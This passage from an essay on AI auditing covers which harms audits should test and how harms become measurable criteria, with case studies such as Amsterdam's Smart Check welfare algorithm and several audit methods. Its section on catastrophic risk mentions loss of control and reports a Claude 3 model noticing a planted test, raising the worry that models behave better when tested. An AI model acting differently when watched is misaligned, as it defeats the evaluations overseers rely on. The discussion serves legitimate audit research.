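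The better objection is that the figure for a single system is hard to interpret. A data centre may run hundreds of products, and the auditor will get different answers depending on how they divide its electricity among them. A small fraud screen may also use very little compared with heating the agency's offices. This criterion usually fits better in an audit of the whole company or data centre, where the auditor doesn't have to divide the electricity. It makes more sense in the audit of a single system if that system uses far more computing than an alternative that would do the same job. Neighbours of a data centre who run short of water also have a stronger claim to a test than the world at large, because the auditor can identify them and measure what they lost.

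The workers behind AI include people who label training data and people who review disturbing posts. They are identifiable, and the harm to them can be severe. An auditor can check their pay, hours, contracts and access to counselling. Under the UN guide, a company's business relationships include indirect suppliers, so a developer cannot exclude these workers just because a contractor hired them. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) also covers the rest of the chain, beyond the developer. Birhane and colleagues describe outside investigators who already do this work, including Foxglove, a legal non-profit that examines content moderators' working conditions.

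To assess how a hiring tool's data workers are treated, an auditor would need different skills and access to a different company, perhaps on another continent. An employer that licenses the tool may not know who labelled the data. A single verdict covering both applicants and data workers would also be hard to interpret, since one group can be treated well and the other badly. The auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the two results separately and applying the labour criteria to the developer, which chooses the contractor and can change the terms.

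### Chatbot dependence and public debate

Psychological dependence on a chatbot ranks high on some of the UN criteria. Popular products could affect very large numbers of people, and some of the heaviest users may be young or unwell.

Auditors can't easily tell when attachment to a chatbot becomes harmful. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day may have given up her friends for it, or she may have had nobody else to talk to. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more, so a link between heavy use and loneliness does not show which caused the other. An auditor who set a limit, such as one hour a day, would be judging how adults should live.

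An auditor can test a chatbot for behavior that could encourage users to depend on it, rather than measure the dependence itself. Using test accounts, she can say goodbye and see whether the chatbot pleads with her to stay, or ask it to stop sending messages and count how many still arrive. Two auditors running these tests would probably agree on the results.

The Tessa case involves another kind of dependence, in which a chatbot is meant to replace the help users already have. Nearly 70,000 people used the eating disorders association's staffed helpline in 2022. The association closed the helpline in May 2023, intending Tessa to replace it, but withdrew Tessa the same month amid the controversy. An auditor can easily check for this dependence beforehand by asking what help users will have if the chatbot fails.

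When an audit tests effects on public debate, the auditor's standard could favour one side, because people disagree, partly along political lines, about what a healthy debate looks like. A feed is also only one of many influences on voters. Yet without an audit, a large effect that no individual voter notices may go unexamined.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) weighs the advantages and drawbacks of quantitative and qualitative methods for auditing the risks that the DSA covers, including effects on elections. An auditor could, for example, sample the posts that a feed showed in the week before a vote and count how many gave a false polling date. That criterion is reasonably neutral because the electoral authority publishes the correct date.

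A single target could still do damage, because a platform could cut false polling dates to zero by deleting every post about the election. *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, from the European think tank CERRE, argues that benchmarks for terrorist content should balance targets for preventing exposure with targets for protecting fundamental rights. The same pairing would work here, with one limit on how many people see false dates and another on how many lawful posts the platform removes by mistake. Broader questions, such as whether the feed makes voters more hostile to each other, fit better in research or an impact assessment until someone can propose a criterion that opposing sides would accept.

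### Catastrophic risks from advanced AI

Multiplying severity by likelihood gives almost no guidance on risks such as an advanced AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths, and a 1-in-100 chance amounts to 10,000. With no record of such disasters, an auditor could defend either probability, and the choice could decide whether the risk takes up the whole audit or none of it.

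The UN test gives a clearer answer. The harm would be grave, widespread and irreversible, so a low probability alone would not justify putting it last. Critics can reply that this reasoning works for any disaster someone can imagine, and that testing for hypothetical catastrophes takes an auditor's time away from people whom a system is already hurting. They can also say that no test proves a catastrophe will not happen, so a pass might reassure people more than it should.

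Auditors can test some of the hazards, even though they cannot measure the harm. They can ask experts to try to get dangerous instructions out of a model, check whether staff can shut it down quickly, and examine whether the developer followed its own rules on when to hold back a release. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's article notes that nobody has set a standard for how much of such adversarial testing is enough, and that testers look only for dangers they have thought of. Models may also detect that they are being tested. In 2024, testers hid an odd fact in a long text to see whether a Claude 3 model from Anthropic would find it, and its answer included a comment that someone might have put the fact there to check whether it was paying attention. A model that can detect a test might behave better during the test than in use.

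Whether these tests belong in an audit depends mainly on the system. A benefits agency's fraud screen cannot design a pathogen, so its auditor should focus on harms such as evictions. The developer of a powerful general-purpose model has much less justification for leaving these tests out. If the results are too inconsistent for the auditor to judge the risk, she can report that as a finding. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East suggests that in such cases the organisation perhaps should not use AI for that purpose, but leaves the decision to the organisation's leaders.

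## Who decides which harms count

An auditor who ranks evictions above late payments, or leaves dependence on chatbots out of an audit, makes a judgment that the people affected might not share. The company paying for the audit, legislators and regulators, expert panels, the people affected, or the general public could decide instead. When Amsterdam built a program to find faulty welfare applications, it consulted experts, a consultancy and a council of welfare recipients, but its pilot never tested the recipients' main objection.

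### How harms become "impacts"

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) looks at how impact assessments developed in fields such as environmental protection. It argues that assessors measure harms only indirectly, through "impacts", which are proxies that the organisation and its overseers have come to accept.

Suppose a company wants to build a factory beside a river. Its assessors estimate how much the factory would raise the level of a toxin in the water. They don't measure the effects on people downstream, who may fall ill, lose crops or stop swimming. To link the toxin to a child's struggles at school, they would need a chemist to trace it through the groundwater, a doctor to explain what it does to the body, and a psychologist who knows how exposed children learn.

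A proxy for harm, such as a toxin level, is still worth measuring, and Metcalf and colleagues think an impact can be real even though people constructed it. They worry that the proxy can reflect the harm so poorly that a company satisfies its assessors while people continue to suffer. Assessors want impacts they can measure the same way everywhere, but a harm depends on the person's circumstances. A count of stopped payments, for example, doesn't distinguish claimants with savings from those without.

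Metcalf and colleagues recommend choosing impacts as close as possible to the harms, and agreeing on them with affected communities and experts from several fields. This would probably make audits harder to compare, which is a drawback for anyone who favours narrow audits for their consistency.

On one definition, accountability requires a "forum" that can question an organisation and demand changes. In an environmental assessment, the developer describes the project and a regulator can order changes to it. In a human-rights assessment, a company typically commissions the work and decides which findings to act on, so it serves as its own forum. Defenders of these assessments reply that the public can punish the company with boycotts and bad publicity, but the public can do so only if it knows what the assessors found.

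### The company that pays, and the auditor it hires

The company being audited has a reasonable claim to help choose which harms an audit covers. It knows the system best, holds the data and can change the product. If it doesn't accept that something is a harm, it may ignore the auditor's advice. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed 152 people in the field, 56 of whom had worked on audits. Of the auditors who answered a question about this, 80% said they had recommended changes that nobody carried out.

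A company that chooses what its audit covers may leave out whatever it expects to fail. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes several cases. HireVue did not let its hired auditor examine its most disputed features, facial analysis and predictions of job performance. Pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games, paid a university team to check its code and its use of the four-fifths rule. The team wrote that it would not comment on whether such games were a rational or ethical way to judge applicants, and it left out combinations of race and sex. Pymetrics then advertised that independent auditors had examined its product. But the team had published its contract and the agreed scope, so critics could see what was missing.

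A company can also choose to be audited for a harm that is easier to rule out than the one people complain about. ShotSpotter sells networks of microphones that alert police to sounds like gunfire. It offered to let the ACLU review its source code confidentially, but offered no data, partly to reassure residents that the microphones did not store conversations. The ACLU declined because it lacked the resources and the code alone would not settle the matter.

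Many residents and campaigners were more worried about false alarms that send police into poor and minority neighbourhoods. In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center examined public records covering 21 months of alerts and found that 86% of the police responses ended with no reported crime. According to a report that ShotSpotter commissioned in response, a gun crime could have occurred even where officers filed no report. That is possible, but Geiger and colleagues note that the company treated false alarms mainly as a waste of police time. Both sides were arguing about accuracy but had different harms in mind.

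An auditor with some independence can resist this by refusing the job. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse, according to the AI Now Institute, an American research group. Auditors have also seen many more systems fail than most clients have.

When auditors choose the criteria themselves, they tend to choose familiar harms. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, more than three-quarters of auditors assessed accuracy or fairness on sample data, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal. Age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only protected categories that more than half of them examined. Nineteen of 46 auditors called it critical to involve the people most at risk, but only two supplied documents showing that they had done so. Confidentiality agreements may have prevented some others from supplying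 them. One internal auditor had seen "lots of sticky notes" at design workshops but had never seen the workshops change a model. The respondents were mostly American, and practice may have improved in the four years since the survey.

Consulting people doesn't necessarily hand them the decision either. O'Neil's Ethical Matrix, for example, still leaves the auditor to decide which concerns are urgent.

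### Official lists of risks

Legislators have the best claim to settle disagreements about values, because voters can remove them and their decisions bind every company. Regulators can add expertise and the power to inspect. But an official list of harms can change when the government changes, as a dispute in the United States shows.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, wrote its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, campaign groups and government. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove all references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice that accompanies the framework.

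The administration said it wanted AI systems to pursue objective truth instead of "social engineering agendas". On this view, the original framework presented contested political positions as technical risks. An elected government also has a stronger mandate than 240 organisations that chose to take part. The case against the instruction is that a chatbot harms people by giving them false voting dates, however that harm is classified, and that companies may stop looking for a harm once the official guide no longer mentions it. The passages on diversity are also partly about who assesses risk, since the framework calls for teams with varied backgrounds and experience.

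NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework for public comment on 9 December. The draft is titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", where SI stands for "super intelligence", and keeps the original's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The wording is not final, so anyone who objects to an omission can say so. Outsiders cannot do the same with the White House's voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, which was finished in August 2026 but had not been published by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

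The European Union had a similar argument over its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the AI Act's duties for developers of models such as those behind chatbots. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. Their December 2024 draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the "systemic risks" that developers of the most powerful models would always have to assess. In March 2025 they moved discrimination to a list of optional risks. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that legislators had agreed on.

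The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk can be read to exclude or include discrimination. The argument for excluding it is that the definition covers risks specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, and even a weak model can discriminate. Discrimination also often arises in the hiring or credit tools that companies build on top of a model, which other parts of the Act cover. The argument for including it is that the definition also names harm to fundamental rights, and one biased model could spread the same bias through thousands of tools.

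The final code of July 2025 lists four risks that developers must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks. The code gives discrimination as an example, but each developer decides whether that risk is systemic for its own model. Most large developers signed the code, but Meta refused. The Act allowed the European Commission to enforce the underlying duties from August 2026.

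Experts were the right people to ask whether a test for weapons knowledge is any good. But whether discrimination belongs on a compulsory list of harms is only partly a technical question, and knowing how models work gives nobody special authority over the non-technical part.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to consult everyone when it began designing Smart Check in 2019, a program to decide which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

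Caseworkers normally did this screening. If a caseworker was suspicious, investigators could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced, and the payment might arrive late. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped software would send fewer people to investigators while finding more of the faulty applications. It predicted that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

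The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

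The Participation Council's 15 members included benefit recipients and people who speak for them. After officials presented the plan in autumn 2021, the council persuaded them to use fewer variables and to drop age, but it withdrew after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should abandon it. Since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, the council considered an algorithm "disproportionate". Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, recalled that the council wanted to know whether the program was "to my advantage or disadvantage".

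The city went ahead and tested the model for bias. It first had to decide what bias meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on four measures:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
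| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those whose applications needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were also more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. When the city examined its caseworkers, it found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

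The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. Among the applications that had not, they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it also seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the change widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. The journalists looked at parenthood, which the city's bias analysis had not covered.

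The city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023. It flagged more people than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The journalists' two accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications, so this comparison is less certain than the rest. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

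Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher cut-off could have reduced flags, but it's much less clear why the bias changed direction.

Managers wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

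The bias tests helped stop a program that would have investigated more people to little benefit, but they did not address the council's broader objection that it was disproportionate to score every applicant to find a few cases of fraud. At the council's figure of 3%, only about 48 of the 1,600 applications would have been fraudulent. If the pilot had shown equal rates of wrongful flags and better detection, the city would probably have continued, and the council would still have objected. The city could have turned this objection into a criterion, such as a limit on needless investigations for each serious error found.

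Elected politicians had little say. City council member Elisabeth IJmker learned of the project in the month the pilot was originally due to start, and felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to vote. She thought the city had followed "many protocols" without deciding what kind of profiling it considered justified.

A good argument against letting the Participation Council stop the project in 2022 is that the city might then never have measured its caseworkers' bias. Amsterdam went back to those caseworkers even though its own analysis had found them biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that this was also a decision, although people didn't treat it as one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have approved any version, because its members feared another scandal like the one over childcare benefits.

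Van der Vliet answered that the council had always said the old system discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A bias test of Smart Check could not have shown whether building that algorithm was a better use of the money.

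### What affected people notice

The Participation Council's members knew what an investigation is like, which is a good reason to consult people like them. Affected people can also recognise harms that a general-purpose test would miss. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public-school educators in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. In one example, ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook's relationship with Hawai'i covered his initial welcome, the growing tension and his death there, but left out his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of native Hawaiians.

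An auditor who checked each sentence for factual errors might well pass that answer, because the harm lies in what it leaves out. The educators wanted auditing tools to show whether an answer reflected a Western or a native Hawaiian account. They also wanted to trace the "genealogy" of its sources, meaning who had passed the knowledge to whom, because this matters in Hawaiian culture. The researchers caution that these priorities come from a small group on one island and may not suit other places.

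Affected people may also reject a remedy that an auditor would consider sufficient. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. Offering them a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of AI in these decisions. An auditor who treated the lack of appeals as the harm, and passed the system once the agency added a right of appeal, would have misunderstood their objection.

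No small group can speak for everyone. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and the council had 15 members. Some recipients might have preferred a computer to a hostile caseworker. Taxpayers and people who may need welfare later also have interests, which can conflict with those of current claimants. Affected people can say how much a wrongful investigation hurts, but they have no special insight into technical failures and need someone else to find out how many investigations are wrongful.

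### What the general public would choose

A larger and more varied group could correct for some of this. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 people to act as community auditors of public-sector AI. The study covered 13 kinds of system, such as programs that allocate public housing or look for immigration fraud. Each participant read about at most three of them, rated how risky a mistake would be, and picked out the groups it might hurt.

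The public distinguished between systems, giving immigration-fraud detection an average of 4.33 on a five-point scale and a program to optimise renewable energy 3.20. Their ratings also rose with the researchers' own severity scores, but only by 0.14 points for each step. At that rate, going from the lowest to the highest severity on the researchers' five-point scale would raise the public's rating by about half a point.

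About 82% of participants named at least one group that the researchers had expected, but on average participants named only 52% of the expected groups. They usually recognised race when it was relevant, but often missed age and gender. They identified parents in only 29% of the cases where the researchers thought parents were at risk. Parents were also the group that Amsterdam left out of its bias analysis.

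The study's design limits what we can conclude from these figures. The researchers decided which answers were correct, and anyone who ticked every group would always have found at least one correct answer. Participants chose from a list of protected identities, so they could not name people with irregular earnings, the main victims of Robodebt. Before they began, they had to pass a quiz about AI bias and read sample answers from a fictional social worker. They were paid crowd workers with no personal stake in the systems. The results are better evidence that ordinary people can contribute to an audit than that they should decide what it covers.

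In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the public to set priorities directly. The researchers gave AI agents invented personas of different races, genders and political views, with 20 personas in each group, and had them choose between two actions in everyday situations. They found 506 cases in which the groups behaved differently. In one, every non-binary persona at an event made its own name tag instead of taking a printed one. The researchers then showed 500 American adults pairs drawn from 306 of these cases and asked which case in each pair deserved priority for a bias review, collecting 8,010 choices in total.

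Participants agreed very little. On pairs that many people saw, two participants picked the same case 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If every pair divided people to the same degree, that would mean a split of about 62 to 38 (0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.529). The choices still produced a ranking because each case appeared in about 52 comparisons. People placed 70 cases clearly above or below the average, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

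An auditor who ranked the cases by the size of the gap between groups would have produced a very different list. People were more likely to prioritise cases with larger gaps only when the groups differed in political ideology, and even then the correlation was weak (0.26). For race and gender it was close to zero. People's written explanations suggest why. Many thought race should not affect the choice at all, so a small gap could be as objectionable as a large one. They found political differences more plausible and worried when the gap looked exaggerated. They also gave more weight to cases with higher stakes and to cases in which every member of a group had behaved identically.

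These considerations are sensible, and a simple ratio would leave them out. But some participants dismissed a case because the stereotype in it seemed true to them. In one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren at the sight of a stranger. One participant complained that the AI made women look fearful, while another thought it "definitely fits". Someone else doubted a result in which male personas called caregivers more often, because "women are more attentive to children's needs for sure". Cases about gender received the lowest priority overall, and the name-tag case ranked 276th out of 306.

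A majority vote could remove a harm from an audit because most people share the prejudice behind it. Alexander and colleagues recommend using rankings from such votes to guide further investigation, recording disagreements, and including people from the groups that the AI portrays. Participants in their experiment chose only between different cases of bias, so it doesn't show whether the public would rather have auditors examine a stereotype or a missing appeals process.

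### Asking who holds power

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that every audit of an important system should examine these choices openly. They worry about "bias laundering", in which officials turn a political decision into a technical target, auditors check the system against that target, and the decision returns to the public with an auditor's approval. Their "power test" has four questions:

1. Who defined the problem? The auditor records who set the goal, which alternatives they considered, and what would happen without automation.
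2. Who controls the system? The auditor finds out who owns the data and the model, and whether the organisation could switch suppliers or shut the system down without losing essential services.
3. Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors? An agency's savings count alongside the time that claimants spend on documents and appeals.
4. Who can contest a decision? The auditor checks that people can get information, correct their data, reach a responsible official and obtain a remedy in time.

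Amsterdam would have done well on the second question. It built the model itself and released the code and documents to journalists as soon as they asked. Other agencies had taken months or years in earlier investigations, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The first question would have been harder, because the welfare department had defined the problem as faulty applications, while the recipients thought the problems were poverty and distrust. The third would have meant comparing the city's predicted €2.4 million saving with the home visits and late payments for people who had done nothing wrong.

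The test doesn't specify what should follow from the answers. An auditor can report that the welfare department chose the goal, for example, but the test has no threshold for when that becomes a failure. The fourth question comes closest to an ordinary audit criterion, since an auditor can sample real complaints and see how they ended. Ragnedda and Ruiu want organisations to add the questions to existing assessments and procurement reviews. They also want affected communities to have a say in a system's goals before anyone uses it, whereas EU law mostly only encourages consultation.

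One option is to divide the choice of harms among several parties. Legislators could set a minimum list that no company may shorten. Affected people could add harms to it, and an auditor who declined to test one would have to publish the reason, such as a lack of obtainable evidence. The company could comment on the list but not remove anything from it. Under these rules, Amsterdam would have had to test the Participation Council's complaint about proportionality or explain publicly why it wouldn't.

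AI Now objects that audits, including broader ones that look beyond the technology, place the main burden of holding companies to account on "those with the fewest resources". Rules like these could add to that burden. Welfare recipients would have to attend meetings, read technical documents and argue with consultants to prevent a harm they did nothing to cause. Even the ACLU, a large organisation, lacked the resources to take up ShotSpotter's offer. AI Now also warns that companies can absorb audits as a cost of doing business, and that attention to audits displaces firmer remedies, such as bans on certain practices. It prefers investigations in which a regulator checks a company against a clear legal standard, as Australia's competition authority did with the travel site Trivago's algorithms.

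Legislators who write a ban still have to decide which harms justify it, and they often rely on evidence from audits. AI Now itself credits outside audits of face recognition and policing software with galvanising campaigns against these harms. The burden on affected people is a reason to pay them for their time and give them their own technical advisers. It also matters who has to prove what, because most claimants will never manage to show in advance that a program will hurt them. Requiring the agency that wants to use the program to show before launch that it has tested for the harms they named shifts that work to the agency.

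## Turning a harm into a test with a threshold

Suppose everyone agrees that an audit of a hiring program must cover people who lose a job because the program misread their application. To pass or fail the program on this harm, the auditor still needs something to observe in the program or the organisation around it, a way to measure it, and a standard for judging the result.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe these steps as a chain, using ideas from safety engineering. For the misread applications, the chain could be:

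- **Attribute**, an observable property of the system or one of its parts: how quickly the vendor corrects mistakes that applicants report.
- **Measure**: the share of reported mistakes corrected within five working days.
- **Criterion**: at least 90%.
- **Hazard**: wrong scores stay in use while employers fill their vacancies.
- **Harm**: people lose jobs and wages they would otherwise have had.

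An auditor who wants to test for a harm has to start with the harm, ask which state of the system would lead to it, and then ask what she could measure to detect that state. If she starts with whatever the vendor already measures, she may never connect those measurements to a harm.

### Most published measures stop short of harm

Rismani and colleagues searched computing research, mostly from 2017 to August 2023, for ways to measure whether AI systems follow ethical principles. They found 791 measures in 257 papers. Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures, and 87.5% of the fairness measures assessed the model or its output. Only 26.9% of all measures came with an explicit criterion, and few of those came with any discussion of where to set the threshold. The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced.

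One of the measures, the HONEST score, is the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A high score indicates a hazard, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the text or how it affected them. The collection had no measures for some harms, including political and cultural effects.

The review covers what researchers proposed, not what auditors or companies do, and it ends in 2023. It also concentrated on computing, so it could have missed studies in medicine or economics that followed people's outcomes. The lead author did most of the classification, which involved much judgment. Google funded the work and employs two of the five authors. Even so, an auditor who picks a measure from this literature will usually have to set the threshold and link the measure to harm herself.

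### Scoring a system against people's interests

Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, in *The algorithm audit*, make that link with a grid. The auditor first describes how people use the system and lists everyone it could affect, with their interests. She then scores the system on 13 features, which include accuracy, societal bias, data security and the potential for abuse. Separately, she rates how much a bad score on each feature would threaten each interest. Their example is a program that grades students' essays:

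| Student's interest | Relevance of societal bias | Relevance of transparency about data |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium |

Transparency about data matters somewhat for discrimination because the vendor might use students' essays to update the program, which could compound an existing bias.

The result for each interest is a pair of ratings, the first for the system's performance and the second for the relevance of that performance to the interest. If the vendor tells students little about what happens to their essays, the result for privacy is (low, high), and the auditor flags it. If the program is also biased, its performance on bias is rated (low, high) for non-discrimination but (low, low) for privacy. A regulator can limit itself to the interests it has a duty to protect.

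Keeping the two ratings apart lets different teams work on them and reduces the risk of counting the same concern twice. But Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their paper is a sketch, and it has no rubric for deciding when a score is low. If the program agrees with teachers on 85% of essays, someone must still decide whether 85% is good enough. The paper does suggest how to examine an existing cut-off. If a landlord's software rejects every applicant below a certain score, the auditor should find out how that cut-off was justified and test how a slightly different one would affect richer and poorer applicants.

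The 13 features don't include whether people can get a mistake corrected. An auditor who treated the list as complete could give the essay program good marks on every feature, even if students had no way to challenge a grade.

### Explaining a gap between groups

Cathy O'Neil's firm ORCAA uses a method that starts with a difference between groups and asks the company to explain it. O'Neil (2022), in *Explainable Fairness*, states the basic rule: no group should fare better than others on average unless a valid explanation accounts for the difference. O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel (2024), in *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing*, present the method for use by regulators. It works as a loop:

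1. The regulator chooses an outcome, such as who gets an interview, and the groups to compare.
2. The auditor measures the gap between the groups, inferring people's race or sex if nobody has recorded it.
3. If the regulator considers the gap acceptable, the system counts as fair.
4. Otherwise, the company can propose a factor that might explain the gap, such as years of experience.
5. If the regulator accepts the factor as legitimate, the auditor measures the gap again after accounting for it. If the company runs out of acceptable explanations and a large gap remains, the system counts as unfair.

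O'Neil's most detailed example is car insurance. The outcome is the loss ratio, the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it collects. Suppose drivers in group A pay $1,000 a year on average and receive $700 in claims, while drivers in group B pay $1,400 and receive $840. The loss ratios are 0.7 and 0.6, so the insurer keeps 30 cents of each premium dollar from group A and 40 cents from group B for its expenses and profit. O'Neil thinks an insurer might be able to justify a difference in expenses but probably not in profit.

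The auditor measures the gap by fitting the equation LR = c + β × Race + ε. LR is a policy's loss ratio, Race is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and ε is the variation that race does not explain. β is the average difference in loss ratio between the groups, here 0.1 in size. If β is very small or could easily be due to chance, the test ends.

If it doesn't, the insurer might propose customers' credit-based insurance scores as a legitimate factor. The regulator then applies a balancing test based on R², the share of variation in one variable that another explains. The test divides the factor's R² for predicting the loss ratio by its R² for predicting race. The factor passes if the result is at least x and the R² for race is at most y. All the accepted factors together must also not predict race beyond a limit z. The auditor adds the accepted factors to the equation and checks how much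 of β remains.

O'Neil leaves x, y and z for the regulator to set, and those choices can determine the result. Suppose credit scores explain 2% of the variation in loss ratios, while race explains 10% of the variation in credit scores, giving a ratio of 0.2. A regulator who set x at 0.5 would reject credit scores, while one who set x at 0.1 and y at 15% would accept them, and much of the gap might then vanish. Accidents are largely a matter of luck, so no factor will explain much of the variation in individual drivers' losses. A value of x that suits car insurance could therefore be far too low for loans.

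Jacob Appel, O'Neil's colleague, raises another difficulty in a comment on her slides. Some costs of selling a policy are the same for cheap and expensive cars, so he thinks regulators would have to accept the car's value as a legitimate factor even if it correlates closely with race. He suggests asking instead for a clear causal link to the insurer's expenses, and adds that "we need to figure this out".

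The insurance regulator in Washington DC (DISB), which O'Neil has advised, has measured such gaps. DISB (2024) found that Black drivers paid on average 1.46 times as much as white drivers for car insurance, a gap of $326 a year. Its *Report on Market Conduct Examination* then measured the gap again after accounting for various factors. *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing* (Nibbelin, 2026) reports that driving records explain some of the gap, but that a gap often remains after accounting for age, sex and type of vehicle. The insurers' trade association NAMIC called the method flawed and said the study did not support the idea of unfair discrimination, since insurers match prices to risk. Both sides could accept every figure and still disagree about whether the gap is unfair, because that depends on whether an insurer may charge people more for their credit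 history or address.

O'Neil accepts this. The Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS) quotes her as saying that fairness is "not a mathematical question, but rather a decision criterion". She also has a practical reason for wanting regulators to set the limits. In a model of a lender that she presented to the actuaries, profits fell as the fairness standard became stricter, so a company that adopted a strict standard alone would lose out to its competitors.

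The method makes the company's excuses explicit and lets a regulator apply the same rules to a whole industry. But it starts by looking for a gap in outcomes between groups, so a hiring tool that picked people at random would pass at step 3.

### Checking a company against published criteria

Lam and colleagues propose a criterion audit, modelled on financial audits. The auditor first learns what the system does. The company then submits documents to show that it meets each published criterion. The auditor checks this evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation, and publishes a verdict on each criterion and on the system as a whole.

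Lam and colleagues recommend that the company run the tests and the auditor only verify them. They argue that this keeps auditors impartial, because auditors don't have to judge their own testing. They concede that an auditor who tests the system directly may be less likely to rubber-stamp it.

One set of audit criteria for New York City's Local Law 144 has 14 items. Eight cover the bias calculation, three cover governance and three cover risk assessment. Under these criteria, the company must justify the cut-off at which an applicant counts as selected and disclose every setting that customers can change. It must also report the uncertainty in its impact ratios, which the city does not require. Its risk assessment must consider the tool from the viewpoint of several affected groups and rate the risks in more than one way, for example by severity and likelihood.

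If a group's impact ratio is below 0.8, the company must justify the group's disadvantage, so a ratio of 0.7 doesn't automatically fail the audit. This process resembles O'Neil's loop, except that the auditor, not the regulator, decides whether the justification is good enough.

The governance and risk criteria help establish whether anyone would notice and act if the ratio, which describes only last year's applicants, fell next year. All 14 criteria still concern bias, because the law does, so a tool that predicted nothing about job performance could meet them all. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion audit can be no better than the law or standard behind it. They all work for a firm that has sold these audits since 2022, so they have an interest in wider use of the method, but also experience of where it fails.

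### One hiring tool, audited twice

In an invented example, a vendor's program scores applications for call-centre jobs. A dozen employers use it and interview only people who score above a cut-off.

The first auditor's only criterion is that the lowest impact ratio must be at least 0.8. She takes this threshold from the four-fifths rule because Local Law 144 doesn't set one. The program selects 52% of the 5,000 applicants in the most selected group and 46% of the 5,000 in the least selected group. The ratio is 46 / 52 = 0.88, so the program passes.

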